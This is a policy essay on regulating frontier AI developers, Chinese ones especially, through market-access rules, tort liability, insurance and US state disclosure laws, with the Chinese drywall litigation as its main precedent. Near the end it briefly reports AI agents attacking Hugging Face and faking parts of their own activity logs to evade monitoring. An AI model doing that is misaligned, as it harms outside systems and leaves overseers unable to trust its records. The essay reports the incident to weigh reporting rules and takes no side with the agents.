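Regulators can also enforce rules through the businesses that buy AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes Europe from its release and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties. Companies that build on a model can also report its developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In the United States, the House report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product,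 according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Without such a list, a buyer may not know that a rule applies.

These controls would probably reach most large companies, which have lawyers and auditors. They would miss hobbyists, hostile users, and firms that secretly run models on their own machines. For example, no market rule would have stopped the attacker who, according to the House committee, broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026, reportedly using a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

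If Moonshot declines to have Kimi tested for the American market, an American host must pay for the tests or go without the model. The cost then falls on the host and its customers, and Moonshot loses some popularity but little income. The rule still helps American developers compete at home, because the cost of testing offsets part of Kimi's advantage as a free model.

### What an American version would do

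The United States has no federal rule of this kind. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that continued for a year could cost about $91 million. That would ruin a start-up, but a frontier developer might treat it as a business expense, so the power to keep a model off the market would matter more than the fine.

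An American rule would have more force than the European one because it would cover the home market of most frontier developers, which none of them could leave. An American lab that spent a month on tests would know that its domestic competitors, and any Chinese company selling to the same customers, had to do the same. For the commercial race, this is most of what one could want from a safety rule. The rule would be weaker outside the United States, where a Chinese developer could release a model in Brazil immediately while an American one waited, unless the American one was willing to launch abroad first.

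A ban on Chinese models, by contrast, would protect American developers from cheap competition and leave them as free as before to neglect safety. It might ease the commercial race a little by removing some rivals, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still race one another. A ban would also remove any reason for Chinese developers to meet American standards, whereas a market-access rule admits models that meet them.

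There is a reasonable case for narrower bans. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some ways Chinese models behave differently. If a test could miss a hidden flaw, passing it isn't a good reason to let a model run a power station. The committee therefore recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but doesn't recommend a general ban. US officials haven't always taken this kind of precaution. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

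The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that it was meant to discourage the use of these models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Such disclosure costs American developers nothing and doesn't make any model safer. Congress has advanced a similar bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

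Trade law favours a rule that binds every firm over a ban on foreign ones. World Trade Organization members must generally treat foreign services no worse than their own in sectors they have opened. A government can defend an exception on grounds such as public morals or safety, but it has to apply the restriction evenly. Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a ban could protect public morals. The United States still lost, in part because it had not shown that its law also stopped American companies from taking remote bets on horse races. A safety test that every developer must pass would be easier to defend than one that only Chinese developers face. It could still fail if its thresholds caught Chinese models and spared similar American ones.

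Retaliation is a more practical threat than a WTO ruling, because the WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019 and a losing government can stall indefinitely by appealing. The Chinese embassy responded to the disclosure plan by promising to "resolutely safeguard Chinese businesses' lawful rights and interests". In October 2025, during an earlier dispute over export controls, China announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets and electronics. It suspended them the following month as part of a truce.

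A rule that treats domestic and foreign firms equally may still provoke retaliation if most of the companies it affects are foreign. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral, because of EU digital rules that apply to both European and American firms. China would find it harder to complain that an American safety law targets foreign firms, because American companies would have to do the most to comply.

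## Court cases and insurance as tests of liability for foreign developers

Liability can cover models that a developer uses only internally, which a safety test would miss if it applied only when a model goes on sale. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the developer even if the developer never offered that agent to customers. Collecting damages is harder when the developer is foreign. A court in Louisiana can order a company in Shandong to pay, but it has no power to collect the money there.

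### How paying for harm changes a developer's choices

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to use it to reduce AI risk, explains it for non-lawyers in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). Tort law is appealing partly because the people most exposed to AI accidents have little control over them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing them.

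Suppose $30 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The tests prevent $50 million of expected harm. A developer that would have to pay for the accident comes out ahead by running them, while one that would pay nothing saves $30 million by skipping them. In general, a precaution is worth its cost *c* to the developer if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* > *c*,

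where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the precaution, and *D* is what the developer expects to pay if the accident happens. In a commercial race, *c* includes the customers it loses while it tests. Liability eases the race by raising *D* for every competitor at once, so a rival that skips the tests takes on a larger expected bill.

How much *D* rises depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI should be treated the same way. Courts can also award punitive damages in addition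 to compensation, but usually only for malicious or reckless conduct.

Negligence liability does little to slow a developer when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because the victim has to point to a reasonable precaution that the developer left out, and there may not be one. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to wait, because the developer must pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability therefore does more to restrain the commercial race, but it is also more likely to slow home firms.

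### Pricing a catastrophe through smaller cases

Courts can't secure compensation for the largest harms, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and the courts themselves might not survive it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes that courts make companies pay for this risk in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure caused harm that can still be compensated.

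Take a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the same flaw has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $20 million accident first. Ordinary damages would give the developer an expected bill of only $400,000. If a court added $5 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the expected bill would rise by $100 million (a fiftieth of $5 billion), which matches the risk of the disaster. (These figures are invented.)

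American courts could hardly make such an award today. It would be 250 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and he wants to loosen the limits. A statute might help, because the Court was partly concerned that defendants should have fair notice of the penalty. The court would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high.

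A developer might also prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without fixing the underlying flaw. It would then pay less in damages, and the public would lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil concedes this in a comment on the same post and proposes making the damages depend on how closely the risk of small accidents tracks the risk of disaster. An agent that deceived its operators would lead to a large award, because fixing the deception should also make a disaster less likely, while a chatbot that misread a medicine label might lead to none.

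No formula can make a firm pay more than it owns. If the developer in the testing example has only $4 billion, the tests save it $20 million rather than $50 million, and it will skip them. Liability therefore restrains a rich company more than a start-up with few assets. For a foreign developer, the limit is the wealth a court can reach. A Chinese company worth $50 billion, with $100 million within a court's reach, would save only $500,000 from the same tests.

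Researchers disagree about how much to expect of liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others. His case is reasonable for American developers, but the gap-filler view seems stronger for foreign ones, because a regulator can keep a model off the market before it does harm, while a court has to wait for the harm and then find assets to seize.

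### One claim against a Chinese manufacturer

The long dispute over Chinese drywall, the plasterboard used for interior walls, shows how this works. Between 2004 and 2006, a housing boom in Florida and rebuilding after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita caused a shortage of American drywall, so builders imported drywall from China. Some of it gave off foul-smelling gas, blackened wiring and ruined appliances, and thousands of homeowners sued.

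Most of the boards came from Taishan, a Chinese company with a state-owned parent, and Knauf, a German-based company with a factory in China. The same federal judge in New Orleans, Eldon Fallon, handled the claims against both, which makes them useful to compare. Knauf came to court in July 2009 and in December 2011 agreed to a settlement that let homeowners have their houses fully repaired. Its total cost was about $1.1 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2020).

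Taishan received the first court papers on May 8, 2009, through the Hague Convention, a treaty on delivering legal documents abroad. Three days later, it told its parent's leaders that it was "not inclined to respond". It ignored the case for a year. In May 2010, Judge Fallon entered a default judgment of $2.6 million for the owners of seven homes. Taishan appeared on the last day to appeal and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

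That argument lasted until 2014. An American court has jurisdiction over a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business with the state concerned and the claim arose from that business. Taishan had no operations in the United States, but the appeals court ruled against it because the company had repeatedly sold made-to-order boards to an American distributor (Orrick, *Court Finds Personal Jurisdiction Over Chinese Drywall Manufacturer*, 2014).

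Gathering evidence was slow too. In April 2011, thirteen lawyers travelled to Hong Kong to question Taishan's managers. Interpreters, lawyers and witnesses argued about the translation, and Judge Fallon later described the session as "chaos". He went to Hong Kong himself for a second attempt in January 2012, with a single court-appointed interpreter, and this time the questioning mostly worked.

After losing on jurisdiction, Taishan still refused to pay. In July 2014, it skipped a hearing about its assets, with the unanimous approval of its parent's board. Judge Fallon held it in contempt, fined it $40,000 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part. The parent, CNBM Group, had prepared for this by telling subsidiaries to stop depositing money in New York banks and staff to use personal email accounts for international business, according to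 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2017). At a board meeting that August, one official assured colleagues that no American ruling could affect the group's assets in China.

Taishan came back to court in February 2015 and paid the $2.6 million the following month. The ban probably had more to do with this than the fine, since it covered the whole group's American business. The parent itself escaped in 2016, when Judge Fallon dismissed it from the case because American law gives state-owned foreign entities immunity from most suits. In 2019, Taishan agreed to pay $248 million. The judge approved the settlement in January 2020, ten years and eight months after Taishan received the first papers. One of his main reasons was that homeowners might win at trial and collect nothing, because Taishan had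 few or no American assets and China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. (Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but a mass claim against a state-owned group would be a much harder test.)

The settlement averaged about $63,000 for each of the 3,948 known claimants. A separate order gave their lawyers 19 percent, which left about $51,000 each. Repairing the house in Knauf's test trial cost $137,000. If that house was typical, Taishan paid about 46 percent of the damage. It also paid about ten years late, and at a 10 percent interest rate a dollar due in ten years costs 39 cents today. By this estimate, a dollar of damage cost Taishan about 18 cents. The estimate is rough because houses differed and some claimants shared a house.

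Even so, the $248 million settlement was about 13 times the combined sales of Taishan and one of its parent companies, which the settlement also protected from further claims. Homeowners' lawyers put Taishan's American drywall sales at more than $8.5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Defective Drywall* (2013). The parent company had sold about $10 million more. A manufacturer that had foreseen this would have checked its boards, so the lack of a treaty did not make liability worthless.

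A claim against a Chinese AI developer would go through the same stages, but some would be easier and others harder.

| Stage | Drywall | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Sales to an American distributor were enough | Likely if the developer sells access to Americans, doubtful if they download the model from a public site |
| Serving papers | Hague Convention | The same |
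| Evidence | Managers testified in Hong Kong | Experts can test the model itself, but training records are in China |
| Who caused the harm | Disputed for some unmarked boards | Harder, because users can alter and rename the model |
| Collection | A ban on American business, then a settlement | Little leverage if the developer earns nothing in the United States |

A 2021 Chinese law makes evidence even harder to obtain by forbidding companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. Plaintiffs could show what a model does, but they might never learn what its developer knew, which matters for negligence and punitive damages.

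Chinese developers also differ in how much they have to lose. Alibaba has data centres in the United States and shares listed in New York, so in this respect it is more like Knauf. A developer that only publishes weights has less to lose than Taishan did.

### The suits against OpenAI

None of these obstacles protects OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. Oregon sued in November for $2.035 billion (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026) and is also seeking stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI,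 claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of these plaintiffs, filed one in October over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a Chinese national sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her epilepsy medicine before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An American developer may thus have to defend itself in an American court over harm to a Chinese citizen, while an American family suing a Chinese developer could spend years just establishing whether the court has jurisdiction.

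These cases are a weaker test of Weil's theory than one might expect from their number. The eight October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety, and a company can reduce that liability by promising less, without making its model safer. Iowa's complaint comes closer to frontier risk, with a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The state suits also cite the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

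The suits also do little to support step 1 of the rival-wins objection, the claim that the policy slows progress at home. Most of the harms come from how a consumer chatbot responds to vulnerable people. OpenAI could add age checks or make the chatbot more cautious while training its next model at full speed. But the states also accuse it of rushing releases with too little testing, and a court order or settlement that required longer tests would delay products, though not necessarily research.

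### Laws that put someone closer in the dock

European and American lawmakers have looked for ways around the absence of foreign defendants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data. A victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

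If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. This could include the representative that the AI Act requires, whose seemingly administrative job would then carry serious financial risk. A sensible representative would want money or insurance from the developer before accepting the job. The Directive also lets a court presume that a product is defective if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, so a Chinese developer could not defeat a claim simply by keeping its records in China.

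The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A court will probably have to decide whether that exemption covers a free model from a company that also sells access to it. But if a European firm builds a free model into a product it sells, that firm is liable for the whole product. Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so if an AI agent wrecked a company's systems, the company would need some other basis for a claim.

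The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Developers would be liable for negligence in design and warnings, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States before offering its system there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a developer that did not.

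The agent's only role would be to accept legal papers, and the bill doesn't require it to hold any money. In the drywall case, such an agent would have prevented some arguments about addresses and translations, but Taishan received its first papers without much trouble and then ignored them.

A more important clause applies when the developer is beyond the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The victim can then recover from the deployer, the business or person using the system, as if it were the developer. The deployer may in turn seek repayment from the developer, so an American company, rather than an injured family, would have to pursue the money in China. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against a deployer that did nothing wrong itself.

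This clause would give American developers a selling point, because a company that used a model from OpenAI could usually leave the case, while one that used Moonshot's Kimi might have to remain a defendant and pay any judgment. It would also make small American start-ups less attractive suppliers, because they might be unable to pay a large judgment.

The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. Durbin and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, where PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still gave its status as introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

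California came closer to a law of this kind with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

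SB 1047 would have done little about DeepSeek because it applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that computing power. An American developer with a larger model would have faced a duty that DeepSeek did not, regardless of what courts could enforce in China. The objection that regulation would let a rival win was a fair criticism of the bill here, although a threshold based on capability would have addressed it.

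### Insurance as a condition of sale

A government could avoid the search for a developer's assets by requiring every developer to show, before it sells a model, that someone within reach of its courts can pay damages. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Victims of a foreign developer could then collect from its insurer.

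Since the 1990s, the United States has required owners of large ships, American or foreign, to prove that they can pay for an oil spill before using its ports. Congress passed the requirement after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and claimants can sue a ship's guarantor directly. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's shipping refused to provide these guarantees, and shipowners warned that oil deliveries would stop. New guarantors appeared before the deadline at the end of 1994, and tankers kept delivering oil. However, shipowners had a valuable market to protect, and a developer that gives its model away may not.

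Insurance also rewards developers for taking care before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover. An insurer that sees a 1 percent annual chance of a full claim must charge at least $50 million a year, while one that sees a 0.4 percent chance can charge $20 million. A developer that makes its models safer, and so lowers its risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, saves $30 million a year, even if it owns far less than $5 billion. This works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. If insurers charge everyone the same, insurance makes developers less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes.

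Insurers have little experience with AI claims, and some are moving to exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in some kinds of policy. AI is difficult to insure partly because a single flaw can affect every customer at once, and ten thousand simultaneous claims are much harder to cover than one large one. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, about a seventh of what Oregon alone is now seeking.

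Nuclear power offers a model for insuring risks that are too large for ordinary insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

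Frontier developers could form a similar mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If four of them shared a $20 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay only $5 billion, which would weaken its reason to be careful. But the other three would pay the remaining $15 billion, so members would want to inspect one another's work and charge higher premiums to any that were careless. Nuclear operators already inspect one another through an industry institute that they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers know more about one another's risks than an outside insurer does, but they would be reluctant to let competitors into their laboratories.

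A foreign open-weight developer would be very hard to insure. The insurer could not count the users, stop them from removing safeguards or recall a dangerous version. If Beijing barred the insurer's inspectors, they could not see how the developer trained the model. The developer might also have no American revenue to pay the premium. A Chinese state insurer might offer cover for political reasons, so the law would have to require the insurer to hold money in the United States. American regulators already require many foreign insurers that sell specialist cover to maintain trust funds.

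The company that hosts the model or builds it into a product is more likely to buy the insurance. A cloud provider can monitor how customers use its copy of the model, shut that copy down and spread the premium across customers' bills. American open-weight developers would have as much trouble getting cover as Chinese ones, so a compulsory insurance rule would favour closed models from large companies. That may be justified if open models are harder to control, but it would also confirm some of Leavy's fears for American open models.

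### When only home firms pay

Whether liability handicaps American developers depends on where the harm comes from and whom the law lets victims sue.

| Source of the harm | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model sold by a company with American assets | Pays | Pays |
| Model run by an American host or business | Pays | Host or business pays, if the law allows it |
| Free weights on a user's own machine | May pay | Rarely pays |
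| Internal model that attacks outsiders | Pays | Rarely pays |

In the first two cases, liability can bind both sides in the American market, and a rule like the AI LEAD Act's may help American firms compete. Liability won't slow Chinese research much. It need not slow American research much either, because most of the cost is money rather than time. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 billion a year and insurance costs it $50 million. If progress is proportional to the money left for research, the laboratory loses 0.25 percent of a year's progress, or about a day.

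In the last two cases the burden falls mostly on home firms, and the internal case matters most for the interstate race. Strict liability for an agent that escapes during research would make an American laboratory more cautious with the models it uses to build their successors, while a Chinese laboratory would answer only to its own government and courts. The American lead would hardly change if the laboratory responded by hiring more security staff, but if it waited six months because nobody would insure the next model, most of a lead of four to eight months could be gone before any court heard a case.

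A government could limit that danger by covering losses above a fixed sum, as it might have to after a nuclear accident. The laboratory could then buy insurance for losses below that sum and keep operating. But the public would be covering the catastrophes that Weil wants developers to pay for in advance, and the laboratory would have less reason to prevent them.

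## Estimates of what disclosure duties cost developers

A disclosure law requires less of a developer than a safety test does. The developer has to explain how it handles dangerous models and report serious accidents, but doesn't need anyone's approval to train or release a model. Three states have passed such laws for frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Disclosure laws should be the policy most likely to defeat the rival-wins objection at step 1, by barely slowing progress at home.

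### What the three laws require

The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from companies under the same control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment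 of risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a short description of each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, copies most of this. Illinois added an annual audit, the first that any American law requires of AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

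| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
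| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while training a model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protection shortly before the bill passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes to the bill.

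### Chinese developers and the thresholds

The compute threshold exempts the Chinese models whose training compute can be calculated from figures their developers have published. The calculation multiplies six by the number of parameters used per token and by the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
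| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5% |

These models came out between December 2024 and July 2025, and the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the threshold. Newer models such as Qwen4-Max have probably used more computing power, and some may exceed the threshold. But a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach it only if it used about 560 billion parameters per token, 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

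Among Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu each have revenue many times the $500 million threshold, so a single large enough training run would make any of them a large frontier developer. Z.ai and MiniMax were far below the threshold in 2024, with revenue of about $43 million and $31 million. DeepSeek is hard to classify because its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose income would count toward the threshold.

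Three industry groups complained that SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, and named DeepSeek. Their letter appears in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). The complaint is reasonable, but the compute threshold would have exempted DeepSeek-V3 anyway.

These laws therefore bind American developers and, for now, few if any Chinese ones. New York's law covers any frontier model "operating" in the state, and that wording might include a Chinese model that a New York bank has downloaded, but collecting the fine would be as hard as collecting damages from Taishan was. Step 2 of the objection mostly holds for disclosure, so the defence of these laws has to be that they take up very little of American developers' time.

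### Paperwork and delay

California's official analysis estimates the state's own costs but not developers' costs. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, might spend "low millions of dollars" a year, and the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for developers.

The evidence suggests that the paperwork is cheap for large companies. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. But Anthropic was lobbying for the bill, and the law firm was estimating the cost of adding a third state rather than the cost of all three. Nobody has estimated the cost of the audits, and few firms have both the technical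 knowledge and the independence to do them.

New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the laws. If that came to $5 million a year in each state and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million. Staff time is harder to guess. Suppose a laboratory with 2,000 researchers assigned 20 of them to disclosure full time, and its progress fell in proportion. It would lose 1 percent of a year's progress, or less than four days. (These figures are invented, and most of the people who write such documents are probably not researchers.)

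Safety tests cost far more than writing about them, but SB 53 doesn't set a standard that models must meet. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that has promised two months of testing can cut it to two weeks when a competitor gets ahead, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The main burden on a company in a hurry is therefore that it can't weaken its safety practices in secret. Anthropic gave this as a reason to support the bill, warning that competition could otherwise lead laboratories to scale back their safety programmes.

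None of the three laws includes a waiting period. A developer can publish its risk summary and release the model on the same day, and it reports incidents after they happen. Even if an unfinished summary delayed a release by a week, research on the next model could continue.

OpenAI has spoken of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security measures for training and testing its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It adopted those measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require them, so their cost is not a cost of complying with that law. OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring and stronger security throughout development. Such a law would be much more expensive than SB 53, but OpenAI gave no figure for its cost.

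Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. His concern is fair for later versions of the law, but the $500 million threshold limits the danger for now.

### Lawsuits and secrets

Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines under each law, and New York's and Illinois's laws give private citizens no new right to sue. Developers face a greater legal risk from what they publish, because if a company skips a test its framework promised, the framework becomes evidence against it. In February 2026, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI read the framework differently.

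Nobody seems to have estimated this exposure in dollars. Oregon's $2 billion claim against OpenAI is about 2,000 times the maximum SB 53 fine, but it would exist without SB 53. California also protects developers. A false statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, and the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. Illinois's audits may create more risk because developers must publish a redacted report that lists any serious failures to comply. A good audit might save a developer money under a separate California law, SB 813, which sets up voluntary audits that courts can consider when deciding liability (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

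Disclosure could also help rivals by revealing trade secrets. All three laws let developers redact them from published documents. In California, the developer has to say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The published parts cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards rather than training methods, so a Chinese competitor would probably learn more from a few hours of using the model. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted versions, but a developer can require them to read these on its premises without taking notes.

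The quarterly summaries are more sensitive because they can describe models that nobody outside the company has seen. The industry groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. A stolen summary could show that an approach works, even though it wouldn't explain how to build the model. That kind of knowledge was useful to DeepSeek when OpenAI released o1. No one has estimated what such a theft would cost. The risk depends on how well that office protects a small number of documents, and better security there would cost very little compared with the value of a month of the American lead.

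### A fine worth eight minutes of sales

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals 23 minutes. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue.

A small fine makes the law a weak deterrent, but it doesn't show that compliance is cheap. Suppose the paperwork costs a company $20 million a year, and the state would fine it $1 million for each of five missing documents. A company that cared only about money would ignore the law and save $15 million. If compliance cost $200 million, the fine would still equal eight minutes of Anthropic's sales. Showing that compliance is cheap requires separate evidence about what companies already publish and how much staff time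 the documents take.

Legislators deliberately weakened the deterrent by reducing the fines. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York cut its planned fines of $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be less than four hours of Anthropic's sales. Developers mostly comply for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation and already being in the habit of publishing these documents, and those reasons may weaken if competition intensifies.

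### California's first year

SB 53 has produced very little public data. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites rather than filing them with the state, so there is no official count of them. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. California has not announced any penalties under the law, and no developer has publicly blamed it for a delayed release.

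In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law has no regular way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion.

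The clearest test of SB 53's reporting rule came when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and some of them faked parts of their own activity logs. A state official told the assembly that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most kinds of critical incident under the law require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and legislators had narrowed several definitions to cover only actual harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had been testing hacking skills, so there was an argument for requiring a report. The state would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

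OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. The first year is consistent with low compliance costs, but partly because the law required so little, so it can't show what a stricter reporting law would cost.

### Whether disclosure slows the race

Publishing a safety framework slows the commercial race only if someone reacts to it, such as a bank that refuses to buy from a careless developer or an investor who demands a higher return for the risk. But the frameworks are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and describes them in its own terms. There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 reports have changed what customers buy or where investors put their money.

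Disclosure can also stop the race from getting worse. According to KQED, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute recently warned that many frontier companies were quietly walking back safety commitments. A company bound by SB 53 can still do this, but it must publish the change and explain why.

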